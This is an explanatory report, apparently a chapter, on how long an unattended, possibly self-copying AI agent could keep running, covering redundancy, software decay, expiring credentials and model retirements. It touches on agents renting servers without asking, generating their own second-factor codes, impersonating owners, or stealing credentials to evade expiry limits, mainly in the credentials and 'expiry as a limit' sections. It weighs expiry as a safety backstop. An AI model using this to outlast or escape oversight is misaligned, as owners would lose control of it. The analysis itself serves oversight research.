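### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

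Comparing several copies is one way to detect damage when no trusted original exists. Von Neumann (1952) analyzed what this redundancy can achieve in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures published in 1956. He began with a one-bit memory that has a small chance $\varepsilon$ of flipping in each cycle. After $s$ cycles, its advantage over a coin toss has shrunk to about $e^{-2\varepsilon s}$ of its initial value. If the bit flips once per thousand cycles on average, the memory is right only 57% of the time after a thousand cycles. Gács (1986) drew the general lesson that information stored anywhere during a computation decays, so something must actively maintain it.

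Von Neumann's first remedy was to run three identical machines and take a majority vote. If each machine is wrong with probability $\eta$, independently of the others, and the voting part itself fails with probability $\varepsilon$, the result is wrong with probability

$$\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3)$$

If three machines are each wrong 5% of the time, and the voter that combines their answers fails once in a thousand votes, the result is wrong 0.8% of the time. Repeated voting can limit errors only if the voter fails less than one time in six, and the result is never more reliable than the last voter.

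To get past that limit, von Neumann replaced every wire with a bundle of wires and counted a signal as valid only if at least 93% of them agreed. This works for parts that fail less than about 1.1% of the time. With parts that fail 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in about 3% of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 in a few out of ten billion. That much redundancy was wildly impractical with the technology of his day. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would have needed 14,000-fold redundancy to run for eight hours between errors.

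The proof depends on independent failures, an assumption that von Neumann called unrealistic. His design repeatedly shuffled the wires in a bundle because otherwise a machine could perpetuate its errors. For agents, the main obstacle is errors shared between copies. Suppose three copies of a note are each wrong 5% of the time. With independent errors and a perfect voter, the majority is wrong 0.7% of the time. If one percentage point of that 5% comes from a cause that affects every copy, the majority is wrong 1.5% of the time, and adding more copies cannot bring this below 1%. Voting therefore protects an agent's stored text better than its judgement, because errors in files on separate disks are probably close to independent, while errors by three instances of one model reading the same misleading message probably are not.

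### Where agents differ from genomes

Eigen's inequality is a mathematical result, so it applies to text as well as RNA wherever its assumptions hold. Cells also show that layered error correction can keep millions of DNA bases nearly intact over many generations. Neither fact shows that a population of agents would meet the inequality's assumptions, several of which look doubtful for agents.

The error limit assumes that every change does harm. Baehr and Call (2026), in *Evolution of the highest fidelity DNA replication systems*, put the human mutation rate at about 100 new mutations per generation. If every letter mattered, practically no child would inherit an intact genome. But most mutations have little or no effect, and by their figures only about one in a hundred falls in a coding region. If a share $\nu$ of changes is harmless, the tolerable error rate rises by a factor of about $1/(1-\nu)$.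 For the 50 KB agent, 90% harmless edits would raise the limit from 1.4 to 14 characters in 100,000. *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution* found that harmless mutations raise the limit for RNA only modestly at plausible values of $\nu$. Prose is probably more forgiving, and *Personality Self-Replicators* predicts that such agents will keep working even when their files change quite freely. But one wrong character in a server address can still stop an agent.

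The sharp threshold also comes partly from the simplest model's assumption that one version is good and all others are equally bad. *Biological evolution through mutation, selection, and drift* points out that under other assumptions, average fitness declines gradually as the mutation rate rises. A population can also survive the loss of the original. *In-Host HEV Quasispecies Evolution Shows the Limits of Mutagenic Antiviral Treatments* followed hepatitis E in a patient who took ribavirin, a drug that raises the virus's mutation rate. At first, the dominant genome made up 25–44% of the virus population. In each later sample, a different genome was the most common, at only 4–6%, yet the virus persisted. A population of agents might likewise keep running and paying its bills long after the original instructions had disappeared.

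Selection is the weakest part of the analogy. It works only when many copies compete and damage slows copying. If an owner or a timer decides when to copy, $\sigma$ is 1, $\ln\sigma$ is zero, and selection cannot preserve the original at any error rate. Some damage may also speed up copying. An agent that has lost the instruction to ask before renting a server will probably spread faster than one that still has it, and selection then favours the damaged version.

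Corruption in agents also differs from random mutation. A bad template can put the same error into every copy at once. An attacker can choose the most damaging sentence to change, and can replace the checksum too if it is stored beside the file. A checksum also cannot detect a false note that the agent wrote itself, because it confirms only that the note has not changed since it was written.

Exact copying preserves outdated libraries and logins. Eigen remarked that perfect copying would be useless for further evolution, which needs some errors to select from. Unlike a molecule, an agent can keep exact backups while making and testing deliberate changes.

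## Measurements of how fast unmaintained software breaks

An exact copy of a program stays the same while the computers, libraries and websites around it change. How soon those changes stop the program from working depends on what it has to do. A process that is already running may need little beyond its own memory and disk. Rebuilding the program on a new machine means downloading its libraries again, and some may have changed or disappeared. A program that works through other people's services can fail even on its original machine, for example if a website changes its forms.

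A long-running agent faces all three situations. It runs for months, somebody or something has to reinstall it when its server dies, and it does much of its work through services it doesn't control. Most published failure rates measure how often old code fails when it is rebuilt or rerun, so they can't be used directly as the rate at which a running agent stops.

### Processes that run for a long time

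Reliability engineers call the gradual deterioration of a running process "software aging". The usual cause is a memory leak, in which a program fails to release memory it no longer needs. Memory can also become fragmented, so that plenty is free but only in pieces too small to use. Eventually the process slows down or crashes. Restarting it fixes both problems because the operating system reclaims all of a process's memory when it ends. Engineers call a planned restart "rejuvenation".

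Cotroneo and Cukic (2026), in *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems*, looked for aging in the server software that an agent would need to host its own model. They ran six configurations for 36 hours each, all with the same small open-weights model. Memory use grew in all six. The three main configurations leaked 1.8, 31 and 157 KB an hour, and even the fastest of these leaks would take about nine months to fill a gigabyte. Response times hardly changed. Each configuration ran only once, and 36 hours is too short to reveal slower problems. Memory use in the leakiest configuration also jumped by several megabytes at a time, which the researchers consider the most likely sign of trouble over longer periods.

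Tools that an agent writes for itself may also leak memory. *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems* (2025) tested four applications written by language models under long workloads, and memory use rose in all four. *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications* (2026), which covers programs in JavaScript, Python and Rust, warns that passing functional tests does not show that such an application can run reliably for long periods.

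A nightly restart handles most leaks if the program saves its work first and a supervisor starts it again. This kind of aging therefore causes more breakdowns, but very few that go unrepaired.

### Research code that may never have run elsewhere

Code that researchers and hobbyists have posted online has some of the highest failure rates. Much of it is in Jupyter notebooks, which combine code with text and results. *Characterising Bugs in Jupyter Platform* (2025) cites a study of 1.4 million notebooks on GitHub, of which only 24% ran without an error and about 4% reproduced their original results. Code in R, a language for statistics, fails about as often. In *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2022) ran more than 9,000 R files published between 2010 and 2020, and 74% failed. In *Computational Reproducibility of R Code Supplements on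 OSF*, Saju, Holtdirk and colleagues (2025) got almost the same result with 460 scripts from a public research archive, even though their software first identified the packages each script needed and tried to install them.

Two studies found no clear tendency for older code to do worse than newer code, which suggests that these failures are not mainly decay. In *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, Samuel and Mietchen (2024) installed the declared dependencies of 10,388 notebooks, but only 1,203 of those notebooks ran, and newer repositories did not generally do better than older ones. *Functional R code is rare in species distribution and abundance papers* reports that all the code ran for 36 of 133 ecology papers, and that the paper's year made no difference. Missing or misnamed files caused problems in 45 papers, and outdated packages in 17.

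Many of these programs probably failed for everyone except their authors from the day they were published. A script may read a file from a folder on the author's laptop, or use a library that the author installed years ago and forgot to mention. In Saju and colleagues' sample, 261 of 264 projects had no file listing their dependencies. Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues (2026), in *Containing the Reproducibility Gap*, built a program that reads a notebook's code, infers the missing libraries and installs them in an isolated environment. This resolved two thirds of the earlier dependency failures in a sample of 443 notebooks. In those cases the libraries were still available, but the notebook's author had not recorded them properly.

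Some of the failures reflect real decay. Samuel and Mietchen could not install the declared dependencies of another 5,429 notebooks, and they suspect the cause was the libraries those dependencies rely on. Better packaging also helps. *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* (2026) sampled 100 sets of code and data that software engineers had published with their papers, and 64 still ran at least in part.

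A 74% failure rate for R scripts is a poor guide to how often an agent's own software will fail, because that software starts out working. Scripts that an agent writes and saves for later are more like those R scripts, since they can also depend on unlisted libraries and machine-specific paths. These dependencies cause no trouble until the agent moves to another server.

### Rebuilding software that used to work

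A fairer test of decay starts with software known to have worked. Docker, a common tool for installing server software, packs a program and its libraries into an image, a bundle of files that can run on other machines. A Dockerfile lists the instructions for building the image. These often include steps such as "install the latest version of Python", so the same Dockerfile can produce a different image a month later, or fail to build.

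Shabani, Alian and colleagues (2024), in *Dockerfile Flakiness*, came closest to measuring a failure rate. They rebuilt 8,132 projects whose Dockerfiles had built successfully, about once a week for nine months in 2023, without editing them. Of these, 798 (9.8%) failed at least once for reasons the researchers traced to the Dockerfile's environment. Dependency problems made up 61% of the errors, unreachable servers 20%, and security and login problems, including outdated encryption keys, another 5%. At a constant rate, each Dockerfile would fail about once every seven years on average. The true rate is somewhat higher, because the researchers left out failures caused by a project's own code or its separate list of dependencies.

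Many of these faults went away without repair. When the researchers later selected cases for a repair experiment, only 344 of the 698 Dockerfiles they checked still failed. An agent that waits and tries again would therefore recover from about half of such failures, although the wait might be long.

In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) repeated 5,298 Docker builds that had succeeded between July and October 2023. Less than two years later, 72% still worked, a loss of at least 15% a year. Among Docker's official images, which experts write and maintain, 88% still worked. Successful rebuilds rarely produced the same software. In half of the images that the researchers could compare, at least 22.6% of the packages had changed version.

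An agent's process can keep running for years after its installation recipe has stopped working, and the fault appears only when the server fails and the agent needs a new one. At a loss of 15% a year, an untested recipe has an 85% chance of working after one year and roughly an even chance after four. In the lifetime formulas, repair coverage for a lost server falls even while the agent seems to run normally. A monthly trial rebuild would reveal the fault while the old process was still running and could repair it.

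Keeping the finished image avoids the rebuild, but only if the image remains available. Malka and colleagues traced 3,620 of the original images to the online registries that had stored them, and 2,079 were no longer accessible. An agent that expects to reinstall itself from such a registry needs another copy elsewhere.

Among software that once worked, failures increase with age. In *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps from F-Droid, an app store that compiles open-source programs itself. F-Droid had already rebuilt each version successfully at least once, some as long ago as 2018. The team could rebuild 83.7% of them, and older versions failed more often. To reach that rate, the team recreated four generations of the build system, fetched old operating-system packages from archives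 and worked around expired certificates. An agent or owner who just ran the old instructions would probably do worse.

Machine-learning code seems to age faster. In *Automated Modernization of Machine Learning Engineering Notebooks for Reproducibility*, Jin, Wang and Nie (2026) tested 12,106 notebooks that had once run and earned a score on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Only 26% still produced a matching score in a recent version of Kaggle's standard environment. One notebook failed because a newer version of XGBoost, a prediction library, requires category numbers to start at 0, while the competition's data numbered them from 1. The researchers had to grade the notebooks on different test data from Kaggle's, so some of the mismatched scores may not be decay. But more than half of the notebooks produced no valid file of predictions. This is a reasonable warning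 for an agent that hosts its own model and lets the libraries around it update freely, though the notebooks were up to nine years old and nobody had adjusted them in that time.

Continuous maintenance probably explains part of why some projects still compile and others don't. *Compilation of Commit Changes within Java Source Code Repositories* (2024) tested Java programs as they stood when their developers fixed known security flaws, and found that the projects' own build scripts could compile few of them. Programs built with Ant, an old build tool, compiled most often, but almost all the ones that compiled were versions of Apache Tomcat, an exceptionally well-maintained web server.

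### Why a pinned program need not decay

Despite these figures, a program that comes with exact copies of everything it needs should run in ten years as it does today, because its files do not wear out. The F-Droid results support this. Missing dependencies caused 76% of the failed rebuilds and missing source code another 10%, so most of the failures happened because files were no longer where the build instructions said they were. When a rebuild succeeded, the result was bit-for-bit identical to the original in 94% of cases, and age had little further effect.

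Nix is a package manager designed around this idea. Each recipe lists all of a program's inputs, including the compiler and build settings, and identifies downloaded source code by a checksum. Nix builds the program in a sealed environment where it cannot use anything the recipe leaves out. Nix also keeps different versions of a library in separate directories, so updating one program doesn't affect another.

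In *Reproducibility of Build Environments through Space and Time* (2024), Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann rebuilt 14,452 of the 14,461 packages that had worked in a Nix collection from 2017. Their larger study, *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025), covered 709,816 package builds from 17 dates between 2017 and 2023. Between 99.68% and 99.95% succeeded, depending on the date.

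The next table converts the failure shares into yearly rates where the ages are similar enough to allow it.

| Software that once worked | Time since then | Failed | Lost per year at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker builds, retried weekly | 9 months | 10% at least once | 13%, about half of it temporary |
| Docker builds from GitHub | Under 2 years | 28% | At least 15% |
| Official Docker images | Under 2 years | 12% | At least 6% |
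| Android apps in F-Droid | Up to 7 years | 16% | Ages too mixed |
| Kaggle notebooks with current libraries | Up to 9 years | 74% | Ages too mixed |
| Nix packages from 2017 | 6 years | 0.06% | 0.01% |

The Docker rows are the best available guide to how fast an agent installed in the ordinary way would break, and the Nix row shows what careful engineering can achieve. Even the official Docker images failed at roughly 600 times the yearly rate of the Nix packages, so software has no single natural rate of breakage.

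The Nix figures depend on other people's upkeep. In both studies, the researchers took source code and ready-made dependencies from a large online store that the Nix project maintains, and they did not test how many packages would build without it. An agent that relied on Nix would need that store to stay online or would have to keep its own copy of everything it uses. Sealed builds can also fail simply because time has passed. One of the nine failures in the 2017 collection occurred because the package's tests relied on a certificate that had since expired.

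Ordinary pinning gives much weaker protection. In their Docker study, Malka and colleagues found that following the usual advice, such as pinning version numbers, explained very little of why some recipes still built and others did not. Pinning one part while the rest changes can even cause a failure. Shabani and colleagues describe a Dockerfile that pinned an old version of the Go programming language but downloaded newer code, which the old version could not compile.

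Pinning library versions after the fact can make software less reproducible than leaving them unpinned. When Jin and colleagues replaced the libraries in the Kaggle notebooks with versions from the time of each submission, the share that reproduced fell from 26% to 12%. They had to guess the old versions because Kaggle images more than two years old were no longer available. The result is evidence against reconstructing an old environment, but it doesn't apply to saving one while it still works.

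### The cost of standing still

A program that never changes also keeps every security flaw people later find in it. That may not matter for a calculator on a disconnected computer, but an agent reads messages and web pages from strangers, runs commands and holds passwords, so an attacker can reach it and has something to gain.

People and AI systems are now finding these flaws much faster. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that the year's count had passed 100,000 by mid-November 2026. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, a share that has hardly changed, which amounts to about 1,400 of the 100,000, or about 30 a week across all software. If an agent's operating system, libraries and harness contained one in every thousand recorded flaws, its owner would receive about 100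 security notices a year, one or two of them about flaws that attackers are exploiting.

The low share supports keeping most software pinned and updating only for a good reason. But it is hard to know which notices matter before an attack, and some leave little time to respond. On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. By October 26, according to SC Media UK, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, although no one had reported mass attacks. A server that installed updates on the first of each month would have stayed vulnerable for another six days.

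TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. An agent that depended on one of those sites could have lost access to it for a while, even if the agent didn't run PHP and its owner had carefully pinned its software.

Any update may break something, but waiting does not remove that risk and can let it build up, as it did for OpenClaw owners who had not updated since June. A sensible compromise is to keep everything pinned, try each important update on a copy of the agent, and keep the old version in case the new one fails. Nix makes it easy to keep the old version because it can install both at once. A person or program still has to read the notices, run the trial and fix what the update breaks, which language models can do in some cases.

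Successful attacks also don't fit neatly into a failure rate, because an agent under an attacker's control may keep running and answering messages.

### How often the outside world changes

Much less data exists on how fast websites and online services change than on rebuilding, but *Knowledge as Code* (2026) provides a small measurement. It sampled 400 checks from agents' own records of past work and reran them. Of these, 109 gave usable information about the world outside the program, and in 78 of those (72%), what the agent had originally learned was still true.

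The results did not get worse with age over the eight months of records. The original finding no longer held for 4 of 12 checks from the last 30 days, 9 of 40 that were one to three months old, and 18 of 57 older ones. These groups are small and all come from one author's workspace, so they could easily hide a moderate trend. Still, if every fact had the same constant chance of changing each day, the oldest group should have done clearly worse. More likely, some facts change within days or weeks while others stay the same for a long time, just as a mixture of fragile and sturdy installations makes an average failure rate fall. If so, an agent would do better to recheck the kinds of fact that tend to change than everything older than a fixed age.

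Programs written by the agents held up better than the agents' observations. Eight of the repositories written entirely by agents had a test command. In five of them, the tests ran and passed, up to seven weeks after the last change to the code. A sixth reported a pass but skipped every test, because the tests would have altered a live email account. The tests in the other two could not run. *Knowledge as Code* counts no failures among the eight, which is correct for the tests that ran, but an unattended agent would have to treat the last three repositories as unknown.

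Within eight months, 28% of usable observations went out of date, a faster rate of change than either Docker study found. A changed fact doesn't always cause a breakdown, since an agent can often look up the new value and carry on.

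## Expiring credentials and changing platforms

Some of an agent's access expires on dates that other people set. A login token may last 90 days and a domain name a year. After that, a service rejects the agent's requests even though the agent's code and memory are intact. Other access has no expiry date but ends when a company withdraws an old version of its API or asks the account holder for identification.

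The table below lists the main kinds. The periods for access tokens, domain names and payment cards are typical values, and the others come from the issuers' own rules. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* covers web certificates. GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025) covers npm, GitHub's public registry of JavaScript packages. GitHub (2024) gives the limits for its code-hosting site, and CircleCI's *New Expiry Requirements for Personal API Tokens* gives the limits for its service for building and testing code. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025) gives the rule for the certificates that developers use to sign software.

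| What ends | Current period | What renewal requires | Can a program do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web certificate from Let's Encrypt | 90 days by default | Proof of control over the domain | Yes |
| Access token | Often about an hour | A longer-lived refresh token | Yes, while the refresh token works |
| npm login session | 2 hours | A new login | Only if it can log in |
| npm token for publishing | At most 90 days | An interactive check with a second factor | Only if it holds the second factor |
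| GitHub fine-grained token | No limit, unless an organisation sets one of 1 to 366 days | A new token from a logged-in account | Only if it can log in |
| CircleCI API token | At most 1 year | A new token from a logged-in account | Only if it can log in |
| Code-signing certificate | At most 460 days | A check on the signer's identity | No |
| Domain name | 1 to 10 years | Payment | Yes, while the payment method works |
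| Payment card | 3 to 5 years | A replacement from the bank | No |
| Identity check on an account | Whenever the provider asks | A phone, a document or a registered company | Rarely |
| Old API version | Whenever the provider decides | Changes to the agent's code | Sometimes |

### Web certificates and ACME

A website presents a certificate so that browsers can check they have reached the real site. Once the certificate expires, browsers warn visitors away and most programs refuse to connect. An agent needs its own certificate only if it runs a website or receives messages from other services over the web. Even an agent that only makes outgoing requests loses access to any service whose operator forgets to renew its certificate.

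The CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate issuers and browser makers, sets the rules for public certificates. In April 2025 it voted to shorten their maximum life. The Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 issuers in favour, none against and five abstaining. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted for it. According to the issuer DigiCert, the limit fell from 398 days to 200 on March 15, 2026, and will fall to 100 on March 15, 2027, and to 47 on March 15, 2029.

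Let's Encrypt is shortening certificate lifetimes faster than the schedule requires. *Let's Encrypt Commits to Merkle Tree Certificates for Post-Quantum HTTPS* (2026) reports that the nonprofit issued 54.4% of all public certificates in the first quarter of 2026. It plans to cut its default lifetime from 90 days to 64 on February 10, 2027, and to 45 in 2028, according to *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026). It originally chose 90 days to push site owners towards automation while still giving people enough time to renew by hand.

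The automation uses the ACME (Automatic Certificate Management Environment) protocol. A small program on the server, the ACME client, requests a certificate for a domain name. The issuer sends back a random token, which the client places at an agreed address on the website or in the domain's public DNS records. If the issuer finds the token there, it signs a certificate, because only someone who controls the site or its DNS records could have put it there. The client then installs the certificate and has the web server load it. The applicant doesn't have to identify itself, and Let's Encrypt issues certificates for free. A simple script can repeat the process indefinitely, without a language model.

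Shorter certificate lifetimes don't stop an unattended agent that has a working client, but they can cause failures if the client is badly configured. Some clients renew after a fixed number of days. A 60-day timer leaves four days to spare with a 64-day certificate, but with a 45-day certificate the site is down for the last 15 days of every cycle. Users in the forum thread *New lifespan is going to be 47 days instead of 90* noticed that one popular client had this problem. Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* recommends renewing about two thirds of the way through a certificate's life, or using an extension that lets the issuer tell the client when to renew.

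If an ACME client proves control of a domain by editing DNS records, it usually also needs a token from the company that hosts them, and that token can expire. Let's Encrypt currently lets a client reuse an earlier proof for 30 days, but will cut this to 10 days in 2027 and seven hours in 2028, so nearly every renewal will need a fresh proof. It has been working on a method in which the owner adds one permanent DNS record that the client never has to change.

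Let's Encrypt (2026) planned to stop offering certificates for client authentication, which programs use to identify themselves to a server, on July 8, 2026. An agent that relied on one could not just renew it and had to find another issuer or another way to log in.

### Tokens that need a person

Many services issue an access token that lasts about an hour and a refresh token that a program can exchange for a new access token. No person is needed until the refresh token stops working, for example because the owner changed a password or the service requires consent to new permissions. The program then has to send someone back to the login page.

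GitHub has recently made several npm renewals require a person, because an attacker with a stolen publishing token can put malicious code into software that many people install. Developers could previously create a token once and leave it on a server for years. In November 2025, according to GitHub's *npm security update* (2025), the company limited publishing tokens to 90 days and moved up the expiry date of any existing token that would have lasted beyond February 3, 2026. A month later it revoked every token of the older, long-lived kind. An agent that relied on its own record of a token's expiry date would have been wrong after both changes to existing tokens.

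Until July 2026, an agent could have kept its access to npm by using each token to create the next. GitHub ended this with the changes described in *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026). Creating a token now requires an interactive check with a second factor, meaning a code or security key in addition to the password. From January 2027, if GitHub keeps to its target, tokens that skip this check will no longer be able to publish directly. An agent will be able to upload a new version with one, but a human maintainer will have to approve the release.

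The main alternative is trusted publishing, in which a build service confirms the identity of each job and npm accepts a credential that lasts only for that job. The agent then has no npm token to renew. However, someone has to set this up in advance, and changing the setup requires the second factor again.

These checks test for the second factor but cannot confirm that a human is using it. If the owner left the secret that generates six-digit login codes on the agent's server, the agent could easily compute a code itself. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) steers new users towards passkeys and security keys instead. A security key that somebody has to touch would stop most software agents.

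Tokens for GitHub itself are easier to manage. GitHub's *Expiration options for personal access tokens* (2021) explains that a program can read a token's expiry date from a header in the site's replies, so it doesn't need to rely on its notes. But an expired token can't be restored, so someone has to create another, and that can fail too. For about an hour on August 10, 2026, the website returned users to their list of tokens without creating the new one or showing an error, according to GitHub's *Disruption with creation of fine grained personal access tokens* (2026). An agent would have had to test the token to notice the failure.

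The hardest credentials to renew require something an agent cannot generate. A bank mails a replacement card to the cardholder, and a cloud company that finds an account suspicious may require a passport, a face that matches it, or company registration papers. Phone codes are easier to handle because a program can receive text messages on a rented number, but many services reject such numbers. An agent could pass some of these checks by using its owner's documents, or someone else's, but that would be impersonation.

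### How much notice web APIs give

An API has no stated expiry date, so an agent depends on the provider to announce changes. Ideally, before removing a function, the provider marks it as deprecated, meaning that users should stop relying on it, and names a replacement. *A First Look at the Deprecation of RESTful APIs* (Yasmin, Tian and Yang, 2020) compared successive versions of published API descriptions and found 251 versions that removed or altered something existing programs might use. In 87.3% of those cases, the previous version had not marked anything as deprecated.

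Deprecation warnings are often hard for a program to act on. Yasmin and colleagues examined 219 APIs with deprecated features and found that 214 had no published removal dates. Only three sent warnings to programs still using those features. The rest relied on documentation, release notes and blogs, which an unattended agent sees only if it checks them.

Di Lauro, Serbout and Pautasso (2022), in *To deprecate or to simply drop operations?*, found the same habit in a much larger sample of 41,627 API descriptions from GitHub. Developers removed operations without warning in 24.6% of the APIs and deprecated them first in only 0.6%. When they did give notice, half of the removals followed within 10 days. The sample probably includes many unfinished projects with no users, so these figures understate how stable live services are. Even in this sample, 83% of the operations stayed in place for as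 long as the researchers could follow them.

A new API version also does no harm while the old one still runs. *Microservice API Evolution in Practice* (2023) cites a study in which two thirds of 500 web APIs let users choose a version. Of the 17 practitioners interviewed for the paper, twelve had trouble persuading users to move to a new version, but five said their teams sometimes switched the old one off on a fixed date. Early web services sometimes gave only three months' notice. A person who checks an agent once a month can cope with that, but an agent without an owner has to find the notice and rewrite its own code.

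Some providers use brownouts, short deliberate outages of an old feature, to alert users who missed the announcement. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026) places them between warnings and final removal. A brownout could easily mislead an agent that retries after errors. The retry works once the brownout ends, so the agent records a temporary fault, and the provider removes the feature a few weeks later.

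### The move to post-quantum cryptography

The coming move to post-quantum cryptography is a much larger change. It replaces the mathematics behind today's encryption and digital signatures with methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Until recently, most organisations planned to finish the switch between 2029 and 2035. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both have moved the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. They say the weaknesses do not affect the new US standards and are not an immediate threat to the public.

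An executive order also moved the US federal deadline for quantum-resistant encryption from 2035 to 2030, and new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027, according to Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, endorsed a faster switch but set no common date.

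An old agent may keep its connection to Claude or GPT beyond the first half of 2027, because a server can offer the new algorithms and still accept the old ones. Most web services have introduced new encryption that way. The agent loses its connection only when the provider turns off the old algorithms, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given a date for that. An agent whose system libraries update themselves will probably stay connected. One with every library pinned could run perfectly until the old algorithms are turned off, then lose access to its model.

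Certificates will change more slowly because post-quantum signatures are large. A typical secure connection carries five signatures and two public keys. These take up less than 2 KB with the current RSA algorithm, but would take up almost 15 KB with one of the smaller new schemes, enough to make some connections fail. Google (2026) therefore plans for Chrome to use Merkle Tree Certificates, which let one signature cover a batch of certificates. Let's Encrypt aims to issue them in 2027, and some of the changes will require updated ACME clients. Today's certificates will continue to work in the meantime, but both plans predate the December announcements and may speed up.

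The new methods might not last either. Otto reports that Anthropic had also weakened the mathematics behind two of the new standards, though not enough to break them in practice. An agent that must run for many years therefore needs a way to replace its cryptography repeatedly.

### A sample agent left alone on January 1, 2027

Suppose an agent maintains a small JavaScript library. It runs on a rented server, submits code to GitHub, publishes releases on npm and has a website under its own domain name. Its owner renewed the website's certificate on December 1, 2026, created a 90-day npm token on December 15, and then stopped looking after the agent. The GitHub token expires on July 1, 2027, and the domain on September 1. The card that pays the monthly server and model bills expires at the end of October. The npm and certificate rules are real, but the other dates are illustrative.

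| Date | What changes | Without automatic renewal | With automatic renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 (planned) | npm blocks direct publishing with stored tokens | The agent can only upload releases for approval | Trusted publishing continues |
| March 1 | The December certificate expires | Browsers warn visitors away from the website | The client replaced it on January 30 |
| March 15 | The npm token expires | The agent can no longer upload releases | Trusted publishing has no stored token |
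| First half of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI change their cryptography | An outdated library may fail to connect | An outdated library may fail to connect |
| July 1 | The GitHub token expires | The agent can no longer submit code | The agent can no longer submit code or start a release |
| September 1 | The domain registration ends | The website and any email at that domain disappear | The registrar charges the card and renews it |
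| October 31 | The payment card expires | Server and model bills go unpaid | Server and model bills go unpaid |

Without automatic renewal, the agent can't publish on its own after the first month and has no usable website after the second. With renewal, everything works for six months, until the GitHub token expires. The agent can then no longer publish, because trusted publishing starts from code on GitHub. In both cases the process probably runs until November, spending money on a job it can no longer do. Some banks automatically send a new card's details to merchants, which would keep the process running even longer.

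An owner could remove most of these expiry dates in an afternoon by choosing a GitHub token that never expires, paying for the domain ten years ahead and using a new payment card. If the certificate client renews every 60 days, the next predictable failure would come in 2028, after the client had worked without a fault for more than a year. The client would collect its first 45-day certificate on March 25. That certificate would expire on May 9, and the website would be down for 15 days until the next renewal. A retired model or a changed API could stop the agent well before then.

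### Expiry as a limit on unsupervised agents

A clear advantage of expiry as a safety measure is that nobody has to find the agent or decide to stop it. The CA/Browser Forum makes a similar argument for short-lived certificates. Cancelling one early requires several parties to act, and they often don't, whereas software enforces expiry dates very reliably. Expiry dates on tokens and cards are probably a useful backstop for agents that people have forgotten about.

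Expiring credentials limit an agent that is trying to keep running only as much as the renewal step does. Website certificates are a weak limit because anyone who controls a domain can renew its certificate. Shortening certificate lifetimes from 90 days to 45 cuts the average time a website survives after its renewal breaks from 60 days to 30, but has no effect while renewal works. Let's Encrypt limits how quickly users can obtain certificates for new names, which slightly slows copying, but *Shorter Certificate Lifetimes and Rate Limits* (Hoffman-Andrews, 2026) explains that renewals are exempt.

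Expiring tokens limit an agent more if a person keeps the second factor where the agent can't reach it. The agent could still look for services whose keys never expire, open new accounts or steal somebody else's credentials, so expiry is least effective against the agents that would worry people most. Requiring approval for individual actions restricts what an agent can do but leaves it running. For example, GitHub organisations can now require a fresh login or second factor before high-impact actions.

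All this makes more work for legitimate services too. Akamai, which sells web security services, estimates that 47-day certificates will mean nine times as much work for anyone who used to renew by hand once a year. GitHub acknowledges that replacing tokens frequently is difficult for automated systems, and its preferred alternative initially worked only with its own build service and GitLab's. CircleCI had to apply for approval while its customers' tokens already expired after 90 days. Large companies can handle the extra work more easily than a volunteer who maintains a free library. An expired token stops that library's updates whether the volunteer has abandoned it or is in hospital.

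## Rented models and self-hosted models

An agent can rent its model through an API or run open weights on accelerators, the specialised chips (mostly GPUs) that large models need. A renter never has to fix a broken accelerator, but the provider can withdraw the model. Downloaded weights stay available as long as someone keeps the file, but someone has to keep the machine running.

### How long rented models last

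OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, according to its *Model deprecations*. Google announces retirements in its release notes, and Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* lists the most recent ones.

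The table shows the number of days from each model's release to its shutdown, or to the day Google began redirecting the model's requests to another model. The release dates come from the providers' release notes, the dates in model names and Google's *Model versions and lifecycle*. End dates after December 5, 2026 are scheduled.

| Model | Released | End | Days available | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
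| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | August 6, 2024 | January 14, 2027 | 891 | 92 days |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 491 | 183 days |
| GPT-5.1 | November 13, 2025 | April 1, 2027 | 504 | 182 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 365 | 61 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 427 | 61 days |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 5, 2025 | June 1, 2026 | 481 | 103 days |
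| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 17, 2025 | December 1, 2026 | 532 | 29 days |
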